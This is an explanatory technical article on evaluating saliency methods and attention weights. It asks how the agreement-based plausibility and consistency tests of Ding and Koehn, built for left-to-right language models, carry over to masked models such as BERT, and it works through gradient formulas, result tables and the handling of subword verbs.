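# Testing Attention Weights and Masked Language Models with the Plausibility and Faithfulness Tests Built for Saliency Methods

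## Saliency scores, attention weights and masked language models

A saliency method gives every word in a text an importance score for one prediction of a neural network. Researchers use these scores to study language models, which are networks that assign probabilities to words. The scores should show which words in the context made one word more likely than another. Different methods often give conflicting scores for the same prediction, so the scores themselves need to be tested. Plausibility tests compare the scores with what people expect to matter, and faithfulness tests compare them with what the model actually computed. Attention weights, which many language models produce when making a prediction, resemble importance scores, and people often treat them as such.

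Take the sentence "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", in which [MASK] stands in for a hidden verb. The correct word, or target, is "do". The foil, the wrong form that competes with it, is "does". Since an English verb agrees with its subject, "pictures" is the cue, the word that supports the target, while "Martha", a singular noun right beside the blank, is an attractor, a word that supports the foil. (Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, use the two terms for nouns that match or mismatch the verb in number.)

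Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated sentences of this kind from templates in *BLiMP*. The dataset has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a minimally different ungrammatical one. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) turned some of these sentences, including this one, into fill-in-the-blank examples. Templates produce odd sentences, but both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so a difference in probability between "do" and "does" should be due to grammar.

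### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The masked language model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Some of these are special markers rather than words from a text. [CLS] opens every input, [SEP] marks the end of a segment, and [MASK] replaces a hidden word. With these and the full stop, the example has eleven tokens if no word splits into pieces.

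The smaller version of BERT represents each token with an embedding, a list of 768 numbers learned in training. It adds a second embedding for the token's position and a third for its segment, then passes the resulting vector through 12 layers. Each layer replaces the vector at every position with a new one that carries information from other positions. Attention is the part of the layer that moves this information.

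Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the architecture behind BERT and most later language models, around this operation. A layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, 12 in the smaller BERT. In each head, learned linear maps turn the vector at position $i$ into three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is the softmax of the query-key products,

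$$\alpha_{i,j}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Softmax makes all the weights positive and makes those leaving one position add up to 1. The head then outputs a weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,v_j.$$

The weight thus sets how much of a value vector goes into the mixture, so a large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. The layer then joins the outputs of its heads, adds the position's old vector back in, and applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately.

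Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and they showed heads whose weights seemed to follow the structure of a sentence. The weights are appealing because each head gives a row of eleven numbers for the position of [MASK], one for each token and adding up to 1, without extra computation. But BERT has 144 heads, and combining their rows into one score per word requires choosing a method. The rows are also the same whether one asks "why 'do'?" or "why not 'does'?", because the model computes them before it computes the probability of any output word.

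### Filling a blank from both sides

In a left-to-right model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The model sets the softmax input for every later position to minus infinity, which makes its attention weight zero, and is trained to predict the next token from those before it. Such a model has to predict the verb in the example from "The pictures of Martha", so the later words "not", "disgust" and "Anne" have no effect on the prediction.

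BERT's attention runs in both directions, so, as Devlin and colleagues point out, a word in a stack of layers could indirectly "see itself", which would make predicting it trivial. To prevent this, they chose 15% of the tokens at random for prediction, then replaced 80% of those with [MASK] and 10% with a random token, and left the last 10% unchanged. The final vector at each chosen position goes to an output layer, which gives a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. In the example, the blank needs an auxiliary verb ("do", "did", "will") because of "not disgust", and the choice between "do" and "does" depends on "pictures".

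BERT does this well enough that its predictions are worth explaining. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports an accuracy of 0.96 for BERT as Google released it, using 4,276 agreement sentences from five of the BLiMP sets, with half of the sentences as the test set.

A model in that state is pre-trained: it has learned to fill blanks and nothing more specific. Most applications need something else, such as a label for a whole sentence. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means that they attach a new output layer and continue training on labelled examples, usually adjusting all the parameters. For classification the new layer takes only the final vector of [CLS]. In the notation of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026),

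$$p(y\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_c\,h_{[\mathrm{CLS}]}+b_c),$$

where $h_{[\mathrm{CLS}]}$ is that vector and $W_c$ and $b_c$ are the new layer's parameters. Devlin and colleagues warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence until fine-tuning has made it one. Even afterwards it can miss things: the *Guide* cites work by Behrendt and others showing that other tokens hold useful context which the [CLS] vector discards.

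Fine-tuning can keep the output at [MASK] instead of moving it to [CLS]. The 2023 study also trained BERT this way on the agreement sentences, using a loss that compared only the target and the foil, and accuracy rose to 0.99. An "explanation of BERT" may therefore concern a probability over the whole vocabulary, a choice between two verb forms, or a sentence label, and the vector to examine depends on which of these is being explained.

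Masked models are still in use, although left-to-right models are now better known. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) list document retrieval, filtering training data and reward modelling (scoring outputs for reinforcement learning) among the uses of masked models. Their own model learns by predicting hidden tokens, with 5% of the tokens hidden in some sequences and 50% in others. *NeoMME* (2026) summarises a comparison called Ettin, which trained masked and left-to-right models of matched shape on the same data in the same order. The masked models did better at classification and retrieval, while the left-to-right models were better at generating text.

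### Scores from gradients

Most saliency methods start from a derivative. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with image classifiers and reasoned from the linear case. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. For text, with $S_y$ the score of output $y$ and $x_i$ the embedding of token $i$, the vanilla gradient is

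$$g_i=\frac{\partial S_y}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in the embedding. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw score rather than the softmax probability, because a probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

Since an embedding has hundreds of dimensions, $g_i$ is a vector with hundreds of entries, but a reader wants one number per word. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) describes three common ways to get it: sum the squares of the entries, sum the entries themselves, or take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. These can give very different results. For example, if embeddings had two dimensions and a word had the gradient (0.5, −0.2) and the embedding (2, 1), the sum of squares would be 0.29, the sum of entries 0.3, and the dot product 0.8. If the embedding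 were (−2, 1) instead, the two sums would not change, but the dot product would fall to −1.2, so a word that seemed to support the prediction would now seem to count against it.

The dot product is the method known as gradient times input:

$$\psi_i=g_i\cdot x_i.$$

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived the gradient-times-input score by carrying the derivative one step further back, through the embedding table to the word itself. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, explain the score as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Ding and Koehn use the same step to turn the output of every method they test into word scores.

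Gradients are noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed a pixel's derivatives swinging sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

The idea is that a trend across the neighbourhood is more informative than the slope at a single point. In the original paper, Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps mostly by eye and acknowledged that no ground truth existed to measure them against. Text presents a further problem, since adding noise to an embedding generally produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

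A gradient can also be zero for an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, and so is gradient times input, though without $x$ the output would have been 0. Their Integrated Gradients method accumulates the slope along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

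$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_y\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $i$ runs over single dimensions, and a word's score is the sum of the scores of its dimensions. The $\alpha$ marks a point on the line and is unrelated to attention. In the example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, so the method can be seen as dividing that difference among the inputs. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues propose an embedding of zeros as the baseline, which again does not correspond to a word.

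### Plausibility and faithfulness

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a bad model or an artefact of altering the data. Others ran experiments anyway, often without making clear what these measured. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tried to organise the results in an opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

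An explanation can have either property without the other. A badly trained model might give "do" a higher probability than "does" whenever "not" follows the blank, whatever the subject, and so get the example right. An explanation that gives "pictures" the top score would satisfy anyone who knows English grammar, but it would be false, because the model would still output "do" if "pictures" were changed to "picture". An explanation that gives all the importance to "not" would be correct, though it would look absurd.

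Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because the better-looking explanations accompany the better answers, but the highlights are unrelated to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also exclude gold labels, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones and a gold label shows what the model should have predicted.

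Nobody can look up a model's reasoning process and compare an explanation with it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness instead rely on one or more of three assumptions. They state these assumptions without endorsing them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so a method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. One objection is that two sorting programs can return the same list by quite different steps. A related axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues requires that networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive equal scores. Gradients always satisfy this axiom because a derivative depends only on the function the network computes. Attention weights are internal to the network, so they can differ between two networks with equal outputs. If those networks do work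 differently, different attention weights could be more faithful than equal scores. A test built on the model assumption is therefore arguably biased towards gradients by its construction.

Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should therefore be alike for similar inputs with similar outputs. For example, replacing "Martha" with "Susan" should hardly change the scores. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such robustness measures difficult to apply to language because text changes by whole words, which makes it harder to keep inputs similar than with images, where a change can be imperceptible.

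The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Every explanation that consists of one score per word relies on this assumption, as does erasure, the practice of deleting the top-ranked words to see whether the decision changes. But contributions can easily depend on each other. In "These pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", both "these" and "pictures" mark the plural. Hiding either one may change little, but hiding both removes all the evidence for "do", and separate scores for the two words can't express that.

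These assumptions are so fragile that a critic can always find an input on which a given method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this inevitable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They think a literature made up of such refutations is unproductive, and they want faithfulness judged by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or it might be faithful in only one region of the input space. They leave it to others to decide how to measure the degree of faithfulness and how much is enough.

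They also treat the idea that attention is "inherently interpretable" as a claim that has to pass the same tests as explanations added after the fact. Ding and Koehn, who tested saliency on left-to-right models, wrote that their approach "can be easily extended" to attention and to masked models such as BERT. Can tests made for saliency be used to evaluate attention and masked models?

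## The tests as built for saliency on left-to-right models

Ding and Koehn's plausibility test comes from an experiment on verb agreement. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, wanted to compare explanation methods without asking people which words matter. Human annotation is expensive, and they argued that an explanation should show what the model relies on, which may not be what a reader would pick. In their example, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname "Kolstad" in a collection of newsgroup posts are in an electronics group, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of that topic, but the human annotator hadn't marked it.

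Subject-verb agreement can replace the annotator, because grammar determines which word should matter. Poerner and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read one word after another and keep a running memory, on Wikipedia sentences cut off just before a verb. The network predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural, and an explanation method then scored the words read so far. When the network was right, the method earned a point if the top-scoring word was the verb's subject. A looser rule, which also covered wrong predictions, gave a point if the top-scoring word was any noun that matched the predicted singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above [encourages]", if the network correctly predicts a singular verb, a top score on "link" satisfies both rules, and a top score on "editor" satisfies only the looser one.

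One of the best methods was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and gives each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. It ranked the subject highest in 86% to 91% of correct predictions, depending on the network, but choosing the word right before the verb picked the subject in about two thirds of them. When the network was wrong, layer-wise relevance propagation met the looser rule in only 52% to 63% of cases.

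Poerner and colleagues admit that their ground truth is imperfect. In "few if any events in history [are]", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to a plural verb, but it isn't a noun, so a method that ranks it first gets no point. They advise against taking the absolute accuracies literally but argue that comparisons between methods still hold. The comparisons hold only if such errors affect all methods about equally, yet a method that correctly detects a network's reliance on "few" would lose more points than one that misses it. Jacovi and Goldberg later listed the paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness. Its stated aim was to find which words the network relies on, but its rules check for the words the network should rely on according to grammar.

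### Cues against attractors

Ding and Koehn treat agreement as a test of plausibility only, and they changed the rule. They sort the nouns before the verb into a set $C$ of cues and a set $A$ of attractors. With $\psi(w)$ as the score of word $w$, an explanation of a correct prediction passes if

$$\max_{w\in C}\psi(w) > \max_{w\in A}\psi(w),$$

and an explanation of a wrong prediction passes if the inequality runs the other way. After "The pictures of Martha", a model that predicts a plural verb should have a higher score on "pictures" than on "Martha". If it predicts a singular verb, "Martha" should have the higher score. The method thus gets credit for explaining a mistake as a mistake.

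Words outside the two sets have no effect on the result, so a method could give its highest score to "of" and still pass. Ding and Koehn call this a limitation that they inherited from Poerner and colleagues, although the older rule would have counted a top score on "of" as a miss. The new rule is also looser about the subject, since it accepts any noun with the right number. Ding and Koehn found an example in a sentence beginning "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". A small Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three saliency methods gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the subject, which must have been "recovery". The explanation passes whether the model really used the wrong noun or all three methods were wrong.

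The rule also works best with scores that can be negative. "Martha" counts against a plural verb, so a good explanation of the plural should give it a large negative score. If the method reports only the size of an influence, that score becomes positive and may exceed the score of "pictures". Attention weights can't be negative either.

### The agreement probe

A word prediction depends on more than agreement. In Ding and Koehn's example, "At the polling station people" is followed by "vote". The plural form depends on "people", but "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than a verb like "sing". A faithful explanation of "vote" might therefore give "station" a high score. But "station" is singular, so it would count as an attractor under the rule, and the explanation would fail.

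Ding and Koehn's remedy was to replace the model's final layer with an agreement probe, a new linear layer with only two outputs, such as SINGULAR and PLURAL. They trained it on Wikipedia text, using an automatic tagger to find the verbs, and kept every other parameter fixed. The effect on the gradient follows from the chain rule. If $h$ is the final vector from which the model makes its prediction, an output $y$ has the score $S_y=w_y\cdot h+b_y$, and the gradient for word $i$ is

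$$g_i=\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!\top} w_y.$$

Replacing $w_{\text{vote}}$ with $w_{\text{PLURAL}}$ leaves the first factor alone. However, the product now registers only those changes in $h$ that affect the plural score, and whatever "polling station" contributes to the idea of voting should mostly drop out. (Attention weights come from the layers below, so replacing the final layer doesn't change them.)

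With a probe, the saliency scores explain a grammatical tag that the language model never outputs. The probe may also find information about grammatical number in $h$ that the original output layer used differently or hardly at all. A later approach avoids the extra training by explaining the difference between two word scores, for example $S_{\text{do}}-S_{\text{does}}$. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) extended three saliency methods to explain such differences and found that the results matched known grammatical evidence better than ordinary explanations did. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used the same difference for an agreement test on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, so the test does not need a probe.

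### Four datasets

Ding and Koehn assembled four datasets, two for verb number and two for pronoun gender. Each pair has one set of natural text and one made from templates. Each item has a prefix, which is the text before the word to be predicted, and the expected tag.

| Dataset | Agreement | Text | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | number | natural | 1,448 | "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" (PLURAL) |
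| Syneval | number | templates | 6,280 | "the consultant that loves the parents" (SINGULAR) |
| CoNLL | gender | natural | 586 | a passage of up to 512 words, ending before a pronoun |
| Winobias | gender | templates | 1,000 | "The bride examined the son for injuries because" (FEMININE) |

Ding and Koehn took prefixes from the Penn Treebank, which has hand-made grammatical annotation. They kept a prefix only if it had an attractor and the subject did not stand directly before the verb, and they dropped prefixes whose attractors all came more than ten words before the subject. These filters left 1,448 test cases from 49,168 sentences, removing the easy sentences in which a method can succeed by choosing the last word. Careful annotation also matters. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark had taken the first subject in a sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to another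 verb. On the small GPT-2, one method scored about 0.60 with that benchmark, while Arras and colleagues measured 0.81 with corrected subjects.

Marvin and Linzen (2018) built Syneval in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* by filling templates with every combination of words from a list. One template gives "The farmer near the parents smiles" and its ungrammatical counterpart with "smile", and covers all four combinations of singular and plural nouns. Separate templates for animate and inanimate subjects prevent sentences such as "the apple laughs". Ding and Koehn selected the constructions with the most distracting nouns. They ended up with far fewer items than the original 249,760, mostly because many sentences are identical up to the verb.

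CoNLL is a collection of documents annotated to show which phrases refer to the same person. Ding and Koehn had to infer each person's gender from linked pronouns, titles such as "Mr." and a tool that guesses gender from names. They kept only passages in which the nearest person mentioned is an attractor.

Winobias prompts have no single correct answer, since "he" and "she" are equally acceptable after a prompt such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because". The prediction alone can't show whether a model has resolved the pronoun properly. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), who made the sentences for *Analysing Neural Language Models* by putting plainly gendered nouns such as "king" and "bride" into existing templates about people with jobs, wanted to know which noun the model had drawn on. Ding and Koehn call the feminine tag the expected one. This changes the breakdown of results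 but not the pass rate, since they always explain the tag that the model predicts.

### Which explanations were plausible

The models were a Transformer with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, an LSTM (a recurrent network with a gated memory) and a QRNN (a recurrent design that does part of its work by convolution). Ding and Koehn trained all three as language models on Wikipedia articles before attaching the probes. SmoothGrad averaged over 30 noisy copies of each input, and Integrated Gradients used 100 steps. This is the share of explanations that passed:

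| Model | Method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | vanilla gradient | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |
| LSTM | vanilla gradient | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
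| QRNN | vanilla gradient | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |

On the Penn Treebank, the vanilla gradient on the Transformer did about as well as random scores, which pass about half the time. SmoothGrad was the best method for the Transformer on every dataset, but Integrated Gradients was best for the QRNN on three of the four, so no method was best overall. The Transformer's lead over the QRNN is largest on the long CoNLL passages. Ding and Koehn suspect this is because gradients fade as they pass back through the many steps of a recurrent network.

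The sign of the scores mattered a great deal. All these results use gradient times input, which can be negative. When Ding and Koehn instead used the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative, SmoothGrad on the Transformer fell to 0.592, 0.654, 0.529 and 0.437 on the four sets. The vanilla gradient improved a little on the Penn Treebank and got worse on the other three.

The overall pass rate on Syneval does not show whether a method merely favours recent words. The Transformer predicted the right tag for only 59% of the prefixes, so the reversed rule applies to the other 41%. In 86% of the prefixes the noun nearest the verb is the attractor, so a method with this bias would do badly where the model is right and very well where it is wrong. Ding and Koehn report the two cases separately, and SmoothGrad on the Transformer does well in both (0.879 and 0.920).

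A deeper problem is that a prediction may not come from any noun. Jumelet and colleagues divided an LSTM's output score into contributions from individual words and from the model's built-in biases. Plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but singular verbs did not. The model seemed to default to the singular and the masculine unless a word indicated otherwise. If a model predicts SINGULAR by default, a faithful explanation need not favour the singular noun, yet the plausibility rule requires it to. Ding and Koehn tested different models, but this result shows how a faithful method could fail their test.

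### Two tests of consistency

Ding and Koehn tested faithfulness by making changes that should leave the model's reasoning as it was, and then checking whether the scores stayed the same. They compared two lists of word scores, $\psi$ and $\psi'$, by Pearson correlation:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(\psi_i-\bar\psi)(\psi'_i-\bar\psi')}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\psi_i-\bar\psi)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\psi'_i-\bar\psi')^2}},$$

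where the bars denote averages. The result is 1 if the lists differ only in a positive scale factor and a constant, and about 0 if they have no linear relation.

The input consistency test swaps nouns in a sentence. When "The nun bought the son a gift because" becomes "The woman bought the boy a gift because", the explanation of the feminine tag should hardly change. Ding and Koehn found such swaps difficult to make in natural text, so they used only the two template sets, 24 templates from Syneval and 254 from Winobias. They paired the first sentence of each template with the others from the same template.

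To test model consistency, Ding and Koehn kept the text the same and changed the model. They distilled each model, training a smaller one to imitate its predictions. The Transformer went from 16 layers to 4 and lost 61% of its parameters, while the LSTM and the QRNN each lost one layer. The imitation was only approximate. The small Transformer's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was 24.92, compared with 17.97 for the original.

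The table gives the average correlations for explanations of the expected tag. (The code of Ding and Koehn (2021) saves scores for both tags on every item, and results for the other tag are mostly within 0.1 of these.)

| Model | Method | Input: Syneval | Input: Winobias | Model: Penn Treebank | Model: Syneval | Model: CoNLL | Model: Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | vanilla gradient | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.160 | 0.219 | 0.289 | 0.104 |
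| | SmoothGrad | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.584 | 0.598 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.239 | 0.450 | 0.219 | 0.310 |
| LSTM | vanilla gradient | 0.532 | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.370 | 0.301 | 0.082 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.242 | 0.453 | 0.190 | 0.071 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.256 | 0.435 |
| QRNN | vanilla gradient | 0.226 | 0.566 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 0.147 | 0.212 |
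| | SmoothGrad | 0.166 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.144 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.259 | 0.316 | 0.305 | 0.303 |

On the Transformer, SmoothGrad improves both plausibility and consistency. In other cases, plausibility rises while consistency falls. For the QRNN on Winobias, SmoothGrad raises plausibility from 0.242 to 0.790 but lowers input consistency from 0.566 to 0.184. For the Transformer on CoNLL, Integrated Gradients raises plausibility from 0.674 to 0.829 but lowers consistency between the two models from 0.289 to 0.219.

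This can happen because plausibility depends on how the scores of a few nouns rank, while correlation depends on the score of every word. Suppose a method gives the words of "The grandmother examined the grandson" the scores 0, 2, 4, 0 and 1, and gives "The sister examined the groom" the scores 4, 2, 0, 0 and 1. Both explanations of a feminine tag pass the plausibility test, since the feminine noun scores higher than the masculine one, but the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.43. Ding and Koehn show real cases of this kind for the QRNN with SmoothGrad. They also show the opposite failure, where the vanilla gradient ranks the words similarly in both sentences but doesn't fit the predicted tag in either. They conclude that an explanation is trustworthy only if it does well on both kinds of test.

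A method that scored every word by its position would be perfectly consistent without reflecting any of the model's reasoning, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider the assumption behind input consistency more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. In the model consistency test, a low correlation also doesn't show which of the two explanations is at fault. The distilled QRNN was a worse language model than the original, yet its Integrated Gradients explanations scored higher for plausibility on Syneval (0.981, compared with 0.797 for the original). *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still presents both consistency tests as measures of faithfulness.

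Ding and Koehn looked for a pattern in such changes by training smaller Transformers that differed in depth, number of heads and width. On the Penn Treebank, Integrated Gradients tended to work better for deeper models and SmoothGrad for shallower ones, but SmoothGrad showed no such trend on CoNLL, and the other settings gave no clear pattern. They therefore recommend testing a saliency method on the exact model one wants to explain. By that advice, SmoothGrad's good results on their Transformer are weak evidence of how well it would work on BERT, even if the same test can be used there. They also acknowledge that each new kind of agreement needs its own test set, and that all of their test sets are in English, which has few inflections.

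### What the tests take for granted

Ding and Koehn designed these tests for gradients in models that read from left to right, and the design relies on five assumptions:

- There is one defined output to explain. The probe guarantees this by reducing the prediction to one of two tags. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that assign scores to inputs, treats this as an open choice for large language models, where the output could be the score of one token, the probability of a whole sequence or the correctness of an answer.
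- The input is a fixed set of words, and all of them come before the prediction. This already excludes some grammar. Marvin and Linzen point out that "No students have ever lived here" is fine and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, so the choice of the first word depends on "ever", which comes later. They compared the probabilities of whole sentences for this reason.
- Every word gets one score. The results with vector lengths show that the way of reducing a gradient to one number can decide whether a method passes. The score should preferably be able to be negative.
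- The scores respond to the final layer. Otherwise the probe can't restrict an explanation to number or gender.
- Score lists are comparable across inputs and models. Correlation requires lists of equal length in which the same place holds the corresponding word, so a swap that changes the number of scored units needs some rule for realigning them. It also requires that a score mean the same thing in a model with 16 layers as in one with 4.

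## What a masked model's prediction is and which words can explain it

In Ding and Koehn's tests, the text stops just before the word the model has to predict. BERT receives the whole sentence at once and could copy a visible "do", so a tester has to hide the verb to find out why BERT predicts a plural form.

Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, tested BERT on agreement sentences from three earlier studies, including Marvin and Linzen's templates. BERT received each complete sentence with [MASK] in place of the verb, and was counted right if it scored the correct form higher than the incorrect one. The smaller BERT was right for 97% of 24,031 Wikipedia sentences with one attractor between subject and verb, and for 97% of the 254 sentences with four. On sentences with random content words, where meaning was little help, it was right 83% of the time. Goldberg had expected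 a network built on attention to do worse than recurrent ones. But the results are only roughly comparable with older ones, because BERT had more training text and could also use the words after the verb.

### Which quantity to explain

Comparing two scores is enough for counting right answers. A gradient method needs one number to differentiate, and a masked model offers several:

| Quantity | Question it answers |
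|---|---|
| $S_{\text{do}}$, the target's score (logit) | What raised the score of "do"? |
| $\log p_{\text{do}}$ | What made "do" likely compared with the whole vocabulary? |
| $S_{\text{do}}-S_{\text{does}}$, target minus foil | What favoured "do" over "does"? |
| PLURAL score of an agreement probe at [MASK] | What marks the blank as plural, whichever verb fills it? |
| Label score of a classifier on [CLS] | Why did the whole sentence get this label? |

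The target's score is the easiest of these to compute, but words unrelated to grammatical number, such as "not" and "disgust", may raise the scores of both "do" and "does". A word that raised the scores of all 30,000 vocabulary entries equally would also look important, even though it would change no probability. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* gives an example from GPT-2, a left-to-right model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient times input usually ranks the word right before the prediction, here "from", as the most important. Asking why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" highlights "dog", while asking why it chose "barking" instead of "walking" highlights "stop".

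The log-probability is unaffected by a shift that all scores share, because its gradient subtracts a weighted average over the vocabulary:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_{\text{do}}}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial S_{\text{do}}}{\partial x_i}-\sum_v p_v\,\frac{\partial S_v}{\partial x_i}.$$

If "do" and "does" shared all the probability, the right-hand side would equal $1-p_{\text{do}}$ times the gradient of $S_{\text{do}}-S_{\text{does}}$. The words would rank in the same order as for target minus foil, but their scores would shrink as BERT became more certain of "do". But "did" and "will" also fit the blank, so the explanation also reflects the difference in tense between "do" and "did".

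Target minus foil therefore suits an agreement test best. It is restricted to grammatical number and uses BERT's existing output layer, but it depends on a single pair of words. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) tested BERT more broadly by comparing all correctly inflected words of the hidden word's part of speech with all incorrectly inflected ones. The two groups together averaged 1,468 words per item. An explanation could target the gap between them.

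An agreement probe is broader still. For BERT, it would have to be trained on the final vectors at [MASK] positions. This is feasible because *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports that probes could recover "singular" or "plural" from the vectors at [MASK], and did so better in later layers. As noted earlier, though, a probe may use information the output layer ignores.

Using a classifier on [CLS] changes the task. The classifier would need training on some label, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and the verb would have to be visible. "Do" would then be part of the evidence. Since agreement is a relation between two words, an explanation that highlighted "do" would be as good as one that highlighted "pictures", so the division into cues and attractors would no longer make sense.

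### Verbs that BERT's vocabulary lacks

$S_{\text{does}}$ is defined only because "does" is a single entry in BERT's vocabulary. BERT splits rarer words into pieces, and one [MASK] stands for one piece. Goldberg discarded every item in which the verb or its other form was missing from the vocabulary. This removed 680 Wikipedia sentences and, because "swims" and "admires" were missing, about 23,000 of the 152,300 template pairs. The remaining items therefore provide less evidence about uncommon verbs.

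One could keep such items and explain only the first piece of the target, as *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) does for left-to-right models. But this can fail for agreement. "Admire" is in BERT's vocabulary, so "admires" presumably splits into "admire" and an ending. The first piece is then the same as the plural form "admire", so the difference between target and foil is zero for every word in the sentence.

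Another way is to add up the log-probabilities of all the word's pieces, but this requires choosing which pieces to hide. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied this choice for whole-sentence scores, which are sums over every token. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. If only one piece is hidden at a time, the model can easily predict it from the others, so even an unexpected word gets a high score. Kauf and Ivanova recommend hiding the piece being scored and the later pieces of the same word.

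The choice affects results even on BLiMP's closely matched sentences. The larger BERT scores higher than the smaller one (84.8 to 84.2) when one piece of a word is hidden at a time, but lower (82.6 to 83.1) when the whole word is hidden.

Summing over pieces creates a new problem for explanation, because each piece needs its own pass through the model with a different input. In the second pass for "admires", the piece "admire" is visible and can receive importance, although it is part of the word being explained. The number of [MASK] tokens also reveals how many pieces the word has. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) deals with this by trying one mask and six masks and keeping whichever scores better on each task. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, but it leaves undefined which input to explain.

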